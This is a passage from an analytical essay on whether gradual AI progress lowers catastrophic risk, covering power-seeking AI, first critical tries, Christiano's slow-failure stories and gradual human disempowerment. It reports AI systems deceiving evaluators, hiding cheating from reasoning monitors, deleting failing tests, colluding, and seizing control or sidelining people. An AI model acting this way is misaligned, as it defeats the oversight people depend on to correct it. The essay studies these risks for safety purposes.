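The case for resilience is weak mainly because it depends on organisations that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to adopt AI slowly. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended, and they concede that the US federal government isn't known for doing this kind of work well. If these organisations take ten years to adopt AI for ordinary work, they will probably take years to adopt it for defence too, while attackers have the open-weight version within months.

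Of the ways the acceleration forecast could fail, only slow diffusion could therefore make misuse more dangerous. Slow experiments would delay new weapons but leave most of the danger from known ones. The lack of a feedback loop in AI research would matter even less, because existing models can already help with known weapons and break into well-protected systems. Even if AI never matched human researchers, it could still help an attacker repeat work that researchers did long ago.

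## Misaligned AI under gradual progress

Misaligned AI could take over even if no system ever jumped far ahead of the rest. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) says he thinks serious risks can arise without a fast or discontinuous takeoff, one group far ahead of all the others, an intelligence explosion, or an AI that keeps improving itself. His argument assumes none of these conditions, though he thinks they would make an important difference and notes that some people consider them necessary for the danger.

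It has six premises, all about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith first put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 at more than 10 per cent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, arrived at 3 to 4 per cent, mainly because he was more optimistic about remedies. To see where speed matters, it helps to regroup the premises into five:

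1. People will build AI systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Power is useful for almost any goal, so these systems will tend to seek it.
4. AI systems will become able, alone or together, to overpower humanity.
5. Nobody will correct the fault before then.

The premise that AI will pursue goals depends on what companies want. They want AI that can finish long projects, and MIRI's *The Problem* argues that finishing a long project in an unpredictable world is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because the system has to keep finding ways around obstacles. Companies would want such systems just as much if building them took fifty years.

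An AI can learn the wrong goal because training rewards behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) gives an example from a much simpler program. Researchers set it to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It built a makeshift radio that picked up a regular signal from nearby computers, which passed the test but wasn't what the researchers wanted. Slower progress doesn't remove this problem, though it gives researchers longer to study it.

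The premise about power is again the instrumental convergence thesis, which philosophers dispute. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of mathematical theorems to support it. Whether the premise is true, though, does not depend on how fast science progresses.

Whether AI systems could overpower humanity depends on how capable they become and how well people can resist. Carlsmith compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in the planet's future even though no single human rules it. If most of the strongest AI systems were seeking power in unintended ways, and those systems also drove most scientific and economic growth, he would consider the human position "tenuous". He also lists what could hold them back, such as the need for money, computing power, factories and secrecy, and warns against assuming that an AI that is better than people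 at something can do anything.

One commenter on *The Problem* objects that markets and institutions rule the modern world, and that thousands of competing AI systems could keep each other in check even if each had selfish goals. Bakers, for example, feed people to earn a living. But many of those systems might be copies of the same few models, and copies with the same goal have no reason to compete. Markets also protect people partly because employers need their labour, and employers would stop needing it if machines were cheaper.

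Speed matters mainly because people need time to correct a misaligned AI. They have to notice that it has the wrong goals, work out why, find a remedy and persuade everyone to use it. Krakovna expected general AI to threaten humanity even if an intelligence explosion were impossible, partly because governments and universities might be unable to keep up with an AI that took months or even years to reach human level.

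AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, asked whether AI would first surpass people at building AI or at taking over the world. Tasks that are easy for people can be very hard for machines, and designing better AI might be one of them. An AI might also refuse to build a more intelligent successor because it couldn't make the successor share its goals. In either case, an AI could take over without an intelligence explosion. But AlexMennen thought this kind of AI would surpass people more slowly and by a smaller margin, which would make it easier to contain and monitor, so the argument is sensitive to the speed of progress.

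### The first time a takeover could succeed

The threshold argument is the best reason to think that slow progress wouldn't help much. No AI could take over the world today, but if AI keeps improving, one AI or a group of them may eventually be able to. Until then, people can test their safety methods only on systems that would fail if they tried to take over. However smooth the progress is, there would be a first time that those methods must work on systems that would succeed.

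A reply posted under Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* argues that developers have to train and test an AI where it cannot kill everyone and then use it where it can, so it faces a choice it never faced in training. Even if today's version is only slightly better than yesterday's, it may have an option that yesterday's lacked.

Yudkowsky made the same argument with a dragon analogy in the discussion under *The Problem*. Someone who raises a dragon in a city can learn a lot while it is small, but once it can defeat the army, all those lessons have to carry over to an animal that nobody could safely test. This is still true if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, and if there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners.

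Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* accepts that there may be a first critical try but points out that little follows from this alone. Such a try is alarming only if failure is fairly likely and people can't learn enough from safer tests. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try at not being poisoned, but people don't worry about it because poison is so unlikely. The Moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from safer conditions that were similar in the right ways.

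We might learn too little from safer tests of AI, because the AI may know it is being tested. Another commenter on *The Problem* imagines a satellite that runs different software in "test mode" and "launch mode", and whose engineers can test it only in test mode. They could fix every fault they found and still have little idea what would happen after launch. A misaligned AI that behaves well until it can win would be like that satellite. Tests of an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone would be more like crash tests of an ordinary car, which are good evidence about real crashes.

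Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered Yudkowsky along these lines. He agreed that nobody can avoid all risk at the threshold, but thought Yudkowsky had not shown that failure was likely, since something that works under one set of conditions usually works under another, as a machine that works in America usually works in Australia.

Shlegeris distinguishes the capability level at which AI systems start plotting against people from the level at which a plot would succeed. If plotting starts well before it could succeed, researchers can catch weak systems plotting and test remedies on them. If it starts well after that point, people will for a time have very capable AI systems that aren't plotting, and can use them to work on the problem. The bad case is when AI systems reach both levels at almost the same time, which rapid progress makes more likely.

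Yudkowsky replied with a rough hypothetical in which two dozen things change between AI that can't kill everyone and AI that can. Careful researchers notice early signs of twelve and correctly imagine another six, which leaves six surprises. If a third of their safety methods fail because of those surprises, he thinks everyone dies.

That conclusion depends on whether all the methods must work or whether they can back each other up. If there are six, each with an independent two-in-three chance of surviving, the chance that all six survive is about 9 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 99.9 per cent. One commenter objected that two-thirds should be enough, since a single working monitor could suffice to get a dangerous AI switched off. This is right if the methods are independent backups, but they may not be, because an AI clever enough to fool one monitor will often fool the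 others.

Yudkowsky is also guessing at the number of changes. His examples include AI becoming smarter than any individual, then smarter than humanity, and AI models writing their successors. If progress is gradual, these changes should come one at a time, with a chance to adjust after each. The threshold would therefore exist at any speed, but AI would probably change less in crossing it if progress is slow.

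### One AI or many

Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid the critical try altogether by never giving AI systems a decisive strategic advantage. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it would take for AI systems to win | How hard it is to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Challenging, but worth aiming for |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to try together | Harder |
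| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power at about the same time without agreeing to | Harder still |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a longer period without agreeing to | Easier than the short-term kind |

Gradual progress helps most with the unilateral kind, because no AI is far ahead of the rest. Preventing it still requires a defence against every weapon a rogue AI might use. The reply under Kulveit's essay lists engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid and tricking a government into nuclear war, among others, and argues that people probably wouldn't prepare for them all. For instance, defending nuclear weapons against a hostile AI might mean giving a friendly AI access to the computers that control them, which generals are unlikely to do.

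The need for defence also creates the coordination problem. A bank may need a superhuman AI to protect its computers from a superhuman hacker, and a company may need a second AI to check an AI assistant whose work nobody can follow. The more people depend on AI systems to restrain each other, the more power those systems would have if they all changed sides, and they could gain that power as easily over forty years as over four.

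Carlsmith suggests relying more on tools that aren't agents, on software that people can verify, and on technology that favours defence. Developers could also stop AI systems from communicating through channels that nobody monitors. He thinks this might work for AI that is somewhat superhuman, but would be difficult for anything much more intelligent.

Even if AI systems can't communicate with each other, their actions could still be correlated. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many of them at once, and one AI's rebellion might prompt others to join without any earlier agreement. The pace of events matters here because if two AI systems escape from their developers six months apart, rather than in the same week, people may have dealt with the first before they have to deal with the second.

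### Christiano's slow catastrophes

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people might lose to many AI systems without any jump in the systems' abilities. In part 1, governments and companies gradually hand law enforcement, business and logistics to AI systems trained to improve things that are easy to measure, such as the number of reported crimes, people's reported satisfaction with life, or wealth on paper. These measures are close to what people want but not the same. For example, an AI can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by making it harder to report.

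At first the difference between the AI systems' goals and ours is small. As the systems become more capable, they get better at improving measured results in ways nobody intended, and their goals shape more of the future at the expense of ours. Competition discourages any company or country from giving up its systems, even after people have pointed out the danger. Humanity loses control gradually, with no single decisive event, and people may survive but have little influence over what happens.

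Christiano's later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, describes how people could keep fixing problems with AI and still lose control of it. Its AI systems learn to make the world look good to the people who judge their work. For example, a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly revenue that doesn't exist. People respond sensibly by adding sensors and punishing collusion, and the problem goes away. Each repair makes simple cheating harder, but none gives the systems the goal of producing results that are actually good. Eventually it is easier for the systems to control the sensors than to improve the world, and they kill or disempower anyone who might interfere.

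In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, training gives AI systems goals, such as avoiding shutdown, that have nothing to do with the intended one. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the systems obey while they are weak, so people trust them with more and more. During a war, a serious cyberattack or some other shock, a few systems stop cooperating, which worsens the crisis and gives other systems a reason to do the same. Christiano calls this a "rapidly cascading series of automation failures". The cascade might take only days, after a slow buildup over decades.

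This last scenario is a clear case of Carlsmith's short-term correlation, and the other two are closer to the long-term kind. None of them needs scientific compression. They do need people to put AI in charge of a great deal, so slow diffusion would delay all three. They also need people to keep deploying AI after repeated scandals, which is the least convincing part. The more obviously the systems misbehave along the way, the fiercer competition has to be to explain why nobody stops. (Losing influence to AI that isn't seeking power at all is a separate argument.)

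### Warnings and patches

The main objection to this is that gradual progress gives people warning. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that fail in frightening ways, and would have time to look for solutions.

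Carlsmith expects people to catch weak AI systems lying, breaking out of their test environments and taking resources without permission. He calls such incidents warning shots. Bigger failures might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. This kind of restraint has precedents. Accidents made the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power, and ethical objections have prevented human cloning. Carlsmith thinks corrections like these could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he also gives several reasons why they might not be.

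Developers can notice a fault and still fail to repair it. If they punish an AI for lying, it may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect, and the test results would look the same in both cases.

Warnings may also become rarer as the danger grows. A more capable AI is better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so it makes fewer failed attempts, whether or not its goals have improved. Developers could easily conclude that earlier systems misbehaved out of stupidity and that greater capability has fixed the problem. Carlsmith compares this to lying children, whom adults usually see through. Experience catching children's lies doesn't prepare people to catch the lies of an adult much cleverer than they are.

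Even a well-understood danger can persist. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but it is still getting worse. A safe AI that costs more or does less than an unsafe one puts its owner at a disadvantage, so cautious developers may have to choose between taking risks and losing customers to less cautious competitors. The comparison with climate change isn't exact, as Carlsmith admits, because an AI that steals money does immediate damage that is easier to trace to its source.

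Hidden faults limit how much extra time is worth, as a small model with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that in each year before the threshold, researchers have a 20 per cent chance of finding a real remedy. In one version that is all that can happen. In the other, there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that they find a false remedy, which hides the fault so well that they stop looking. If q is the yearly chance of a real remedy, h the chance of a false one and T the number of years, the probability that the fault is still there at the threshold is

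1 − q/(q + h) × (1 − (1 − q − h)^T).

| Years before the threshold | Fault remains, no false remedies | Fault remains, false remedies possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 56% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 33% |

Thirty years of work almost eliminates the risk if there are no false remedies. When false remedies are possible, the risk never falls below h/(q + h), or one in three, and nearly all the benefit of waiting comes in the first decade. Real researchers can discover that a remedy was false and start again, so the true risk should lie somewhere between the two columns. How much slow progress protects people therefore depends on how often researchers mistake a false remedy for a real one, and on whether they keep checking afterwards.

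Successful patches can even make things worse. If they prevent every small accident, people may build much stronger systems with the same fault. Less effective patches might allow a series of public disasters that lead to a ban.

### A three-year window

Shlegeris is one of the few people to have put a number on the value of extra time, in an August 2025 discussion under *The Problem*. The essay had claimed that AI vastly outstrips people at a task almost as soon as it can do it. A reader pointed out that this was false of chess, essay writing and computer programming, among other things. Someone defending the essay conceded that the sentence was exaggerated, and offered to say instead that within a handful of years people usually can't compete.

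Shlegeris thought this small correction changed the argument a great deal. If AI systems about as good as people exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the danger will be much more obvious to everyone. Researchers could study misalignment in those systems and use them to do safety research and guard against stronger ones. Shlegeris said a three-year window made takeover look three times less likely.

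This is one expert's judgement, with no published model behind it, but it is useful because Shlegeris takes the risk seriously. In the same discussion he put the overall probability of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent. If a window cuts the risk to a third, the risk with a window can't be more than 33 per cent, so his overall figure must include some chance that there is no window. For example, a risk of 75 per cent without a window and 25 per cent with one would give 35 per cent overall if a window were 80 per cent likely. On those numbers, someone who learned that progress would be gradual should lower their estimate only from 35 to 25 per cent.

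One contributor to the essay doubted that the window would help much. This contributor found each way it might save us far-fetched (such as a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems think, or human-level AI solving the problem for us), and thought that if one failed, the others probably would too. This is a fair warning against adding up the chances of many different solutions, but it doesn't show that those chances are small.

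Another participant was more hopeful, and thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that AI systems wouldn't start plotting in most situations until somewhat after they had surpassed the best human experts at nearly everything. Suppose that a company then had AI workers doing the equivalent of three million years of human labour each year, at fifty times human speed, and put a fifth of that labour into safety. In two months, it would get about as much safety work done as 10,000 experts could in eight years, and in six months as much as they could in twenty-five.

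If that is right, the number of calendar years before the threshold matters less than how much good research fits into them. This hope depends on AI being able to replace human researchers. If AI never reaches parity, it can't do decades of safety research in a few months, though it would also be less dangerous. The research must also not have to wait for experiments on scarce chips, and the AI doing it has to be trying to do it well.

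### Evidence from real systems

Researchers have already seen clumsy deception in AI systems. *The Problem* cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which a model given secret instructions in training hid them during evaluation. It also reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators to get released. Later that year, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview.

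These look like the early signs that Garfinkel expected. MIRI is more pessimistic, warning that some observers see the first AI systems plot badly against their evaluators and conclude too soon that the behaviour is harmless. Anthropic's researchers planted the secret instructions themselves, however, so their experiment shows that a model can conceal such instructions, but not that it would acquire them through ordinary training.

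There is also disagreement over whether people are keeping up with simpler faults. In the 2025 discussion under *The Problem*, Yudkowsky pointed out that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting tests that its code had failed instead of rewriting the code. He asked how many new failures people would have to see before they expected another. Shlegeris replied that this was a poor example of a surprise, since many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted it years earlier. Another commenter said that such cheating had become less common as developers' methods improved, even as the models became more capable. That is what one would hope to see if gradual progress helps, but the commenter relied on anecdotes and Anthropic's own figures.

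A fall in visible cheating can also mislead people who monitor only a model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025), a team led from OpenAI, penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong enough pressure, the model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but still often cheated.

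This is almost exactly what Carlsmith predicted about punishing lies. The researchers could see the difference because they also looked at what the model did. Other developers may be less careful, or may give AI systems work whose results are hard for anyone to check.

AI systems doing safety research would face the same difficulty. They could try hundreds of fixes for a fault if they could check whether each one reduced it. They couldn't do this for a fault that nobody has noticed or that a model hides during tests, and a fix that only hid the fault would score as well as one that removed it.

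Together, these results suggest that researchers can learn something before the threshold but won't automatically learn enough. Extra years would therefore be valuable, so this argument for catastrophe depends on the speed of progress. It would hardly depend on speed, though, if false remedies were as common as the pessimists fear.

How much slow progress helps also depends on its cause. If AI fails to speed up AI research, that is probably the best case for finding faults, because each generation of systems will stay in use longer before a stronger one replaces it. Slow laboratory experiments would help much less, because they barely affect how quickly AI learns to deceive. If AI never matches human researchers, it may never be able to overpower humanity. But an AI that is mediocre at science could still be very good at manipulating people, and there could be millions of copies of it.

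Slow diffusion would keep AI out of armies, power grids and government offices for longer, which would postpone Christiano's scenarios. But it would also mean fewer accidents like the one with the factory and its auditors, and so fewer chances to find out what is wrong with AI systems before they run critical institutions.

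## Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control of the future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people to function, and that AI could end this dependence. The argument requires only that companies, governments and individuals each find it worthwhile to use AI instead of people, whereas Christiano's slow catastrophes require AI systems with the wrong goals.

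It has six steps:

1. Large institutions serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and shopping, and partly because the institutions need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all these roles.
3. Firms and states that keep people in place lose to those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people drift away from what people want.
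5. A loss of influence in the economy, culture or the state makes further losses easier in the other two.
6. Eventually people can no longer win their influence back.

The dependence is clearest in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. People therefore supply most of the work and most of the demand. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and can pay for it because someone wants the customer's work too. If AI did all the work, wages would no longer tie production to what people want.

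The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough for this starting point to be right. If they don't, the outlook is worse, because people start with less influence and weaker means of defending it.

Employers have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. A person takes decades to raise and train, needs sleep, and is covered by minimum wage laws, safety rules and payroll taxes. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, and few such rules apply to it. The switch could even start before the AI is ready. Students who expect AI to take over translation won't spend years learning it, and firms won't pay to train them. This part of the argument depends on what people expect of AI, since the skills disappear whether or not the AI arrives.

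Culture depends on people to adopt its ideas and customs, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as competitors for human followers. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would eventually lose its believers, which limits how harmful a popular belief can be. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, they could keep such a belief going with hardly any human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's AI act like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

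### A state that doesn't need its citizens

The state is the clearest example of the whole chain. Governments need tax revenue from workers, so they have a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. They also need soldiers and police officers, who come from the population and can refuse to fire on it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance did much to make states responsive to their citizens.

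Suppose that companies replace most of their workers with AI over thirty years. Income tax revenue mostly disappears, and the government taxes the profits of AI companies instead. People who have lost their wages live on state payments. The government no longer needs voters' taxes, and it can threaten to stop their payments. A finance minister choosing between a university and a data centre gets more revenue from the data centre.

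Meanwhile the army buys autonomous weapons because its rivals have them, and the police buy software that predicts unrest. A general ordered to suppress a protest no longer depends on soldiers who might refuse. Parliament still meets, but AI systems draft the laws and explain them to ministers and voters, and nobody can check the work without another AI system. Citizens can lose their leverage this way without anyone planning a coup. If the government then cuts the payment or cancels an election, they can't strike because they have no jobs, can't withhold taxes because they owe none, and can't hope that soldiers will mutiny.

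The evidence for the link between taxes and representation comes mainly from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares AI revenue to this kind of income, using Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It calls for governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their people. Its claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get a good deal of the oil money but have little say in government. Their situation is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

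Norway is a counterexample, as *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out. It is a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from, but it doesn't show whether they would survive if the state needed neither workers nor soldiers.

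Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the paper's conclusion but doubts that taxes matter much. He recalls Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign remarks about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no income tax. Those Americans could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's influence comes more from their ability to rebel or stop working. If he is right, people in a country that automated its offices but kept a human army would retain a good deal of protection against losing influence.

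### How losses spread and become permanent

People might hope to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by having the state redistribute income from AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys such policies for conditions ranging from AI as a tool to AI that does all essential work. These policies could keep people comfortable after wages collapse, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that they also make people more dependent on the state just as the state is losing its reasons to respond to them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising to protect it, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect their business.

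The losses could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their share of economic and political power shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because wages can rise while labour's share of output falls. The average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so if the share falls from 60 to 30 per cent while output per worker triples, wages rise by half. *Resolving the automation paradox* gives a formal reason to expect this pattern. It estimates that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, so a technology that lowered the share could raise pay. However, the paper warns that democracy could suffer if workers own little of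 the capital. Simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Kulveit and colleagues adapt, show wages rising for a while as automation spreads, then collapsing before AI has taken over every task. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that workers are not being disempowered.

Permanence is the hardest step to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone isn't enough. Most of us depend completely on farmers but haven't lost control to them, partly because they also depend on us. The argument for permanence is that AI would end this mutual dependence, and with it the leverage that people have used to recover lost rights through strikes, taxes and mutinies. This is plausible if a state has automated its army, but much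 less so if it has automated only tax administration.

The point of no return could also come long before any visible disaster. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who estimated in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. The gap reflects how hard it is to build robots that could replace human workers. Nobody can check these estimates, but it is useful to separate loss of control from extinction, because people could still be healthy and prosperous when they lose their last chance to change course.

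### What the argument needs

None of the six steps requires a jump in AI ability or a century of scientific progress in a decade. Kulveit and colleagues write that humans could lose influence through many small shifts, without any single transformative advance.

The argument for gradual loss of human influence depends little on the rate of change, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose people direct 95 per cent of the world's resources and AI systems direct 5 per cent. The resources people direct grow by 2 per cent a year, and those AI systems direct grow by 8 per cent. After about 103 years, the shares have swapped. If everything happened ten times faster, the shares would swap in about ten years.

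The argument depends on AI that can replace people almost everywhere. This is a stronger requirement than parity, which concerns only researchers' thinking work. If AI matched every scientist but couldn't repair a roof, roofers would keep their bargaining power. If AI never reaches parity, the full argument fails, because institutions would still need people for some of their most important work. A weaker version could still hold, in which a state needs a few thousand scientists and engineers and can ignore everyone else.

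AI also has to spread before humans lose influence, so slow diffusion would postpone the loss. Slow experiments might delay the robots, and the lack of a feedback loop might mean AI takes longer to become good enough, but neither would stop the process.

Delay could still help if people use it, especially if they act early. A union can demand a law against automated policing while its members still run the railways, but forty years later it may have no members. In that sense the argument depends on speed, though a society that wasted the extra decades would only postpone its loss of influence. Part of the argument about culture depends on speed more directly. Societies slowly learn to resist spam, propaganda and addictive products, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could produce new kinds faster than people learn to resist them.

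Mowshowitz notes that a "gradual" loss of human influence, like a "slow" takeoff, could take just a few years. He reports that Benjamin Todd, the writer who scored the AI forecasts, summarised the process as taking perhaps 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come even sooner. Many people who worry about gradual disempowerment also expect very fast progress. Their timetable depends on that expectation, but the argument would still work if the process took a century.

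### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

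Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which several problems combine, though society might have survived any one of them alone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe anything they read can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

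Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in visible collapse, whereas in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, shops could still be full and public services excellent long after people had lost their influence over society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach everywhere, but the world recovered from it, so it gives little support to the idea that the damage would be permanent.

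Accumulative risk also seems to depend on speed more than gradual disempowerment does, because societies repair damage. Suppose AI does 5 points of damage a year, society repairs a tenth of the total each year, and society collapses when the total reaches 40. Damage climbs towards 50 and passes 40 after about fifteen years. If AI does only 2 points of damage a year, the total levels off at 20 and society never collapses. Kasirzadeh expects the capacity for repair to shrink as damage mounts, which would make slow accumulation more dangerous than in this model, but the harms would still have to arrive faster than people can deal with them.

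### Who would be left in charge

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that AI could leave most people without influence, but doubts that everyone would lose it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing scenarios either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people.

If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own them. If they do earn wages, competition from newly made AI workers might push those wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax whatever remained at more than 50 per cent. People with money would also keep shaping culture, because they would choose what to watch and read. People manipulated by AI would visibly do badly, and others would avoid copying them.

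Davidson finds it hardest to see how the top leaders would lose power. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI is truthful, it will warn them of what is coming, and they are few enough to agree on how to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

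Mowshowitz answers similar objections from the economist Tyler Cowen by arguing that owning an AI isn't the same as controlling it, and that owners who insist on approving its decisions will lose to those who let it act on its own. The British government, for example, acts in the king's name, but the king decides almost nothing. But most shareholders know little about their companies' daily work, and they still collect dividends. An owner can give up day-to-day control and keep the benefits, provided that the courts still enforce ownership and the owner can still sell.

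Ownership may not protect people for long in a fast-growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. This reply to Davidson is strongest if growth is rapid, because old fortunes lose importance only when new ones grow much faster.

Two formal models from 2026 suggest that even helpful AI could erode human control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a single AI that tries to maximise human welfare. If people's power to overrule it sometimes gets in the way and adds little to measured welfare, the AI's best strategy is to leave people with formal authority but no real power. This requires neither competition nor a malicious goal. Davidson could fairly reply that an AI is not well aligned if it cares about welfare but gives almost no weight to people's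 control over their own lives. But well-meaning developers could still build such an AI.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI. It compares what the person could have achieved alone with what they can expect to achieve as the relationship continues. Under the model's assumptions, the person can lose the ability to get what they want without the adviser, even though their goals never change. Similarly, a driver who has used satellite navigation for ten years may struggle to find the way without it. The model covers only one person, though, and a society in which some people keep the old skills might do better.

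Davidson also makes the strongest case he can for the argument he criticises. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Their AI systems don't seek power but are slightly misaligned, and the people who hand over the most to them get ahead. Those people come to believe it's fine for AI to pursue its own projects, and they prefer AI that doesn't warn them about the future. Cautious people invest sensibly and become a shrinking minority. Davidson finds this more convincing than he expected, but he doubts that slight misalignment would last. Millions of AI researchers thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people would probably either fix it or be badly misaligned themselves.

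That last objection assumes very rapid AI research. If AI never speeds up research on its own faults, slightly misaligned systems could remain in use for decades. This is one of the few places where the case for catastrophe would be stronger if the acceleration forecasts were wrong.

If Davidson's criticism is right, all but a few hundred of the world's eight billion people still lose their influence. He considers this a real risk and says it could happen through markets and culture, without anyone deliberately seizing power.

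### Whether people would notice and resist

Davidson thinks that a gradual process would let people understand the problem as it emerged and respond with the help of powerful AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from sociology, that the gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance this time because many of the affected workers are skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

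These examples also support the opposing view. As Jedlička concedes, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The Hollywood strike gave writers leverage because studios still needed them. Resistance should be strongest in a middle period, when many people have lost their jobs but employers and armies still need the rest. If diffusion is slow, that period could last for decades. This is the best reason to think that slow diffusion would reduce the risk as well as postpone it.

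People would also have to recognise what was happening. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, suggests that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. If the human on such a team mostly passes on the AI's judgements, employment figures will look normal even though that person no longer shapes the work.

Jedlička also doubts that the loss of influence would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and will adopt it at different speeds. Some countries could hold back and learn from the mistakes of others. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the countries that hold back would fall behind, and that the strongest economies would then be those where people have the least influence. That worry depends on how much richer and better armed full automation makes a country. If the advantage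 were only a few per cent of GDP, many countries might choose not to automate fully.

The most familiar objection is that machines have taken over weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people have found other work each time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks, so people could move to work that machines couldn't do. A calculator does sums, but a person has to decide which sums are needed, and AI can increasingly do that too. The historical record is therefore good evidence about AI that does half of what people do, but almost no evidence about AI that does everything, including the new jobs.

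### Early evidence from the labour market

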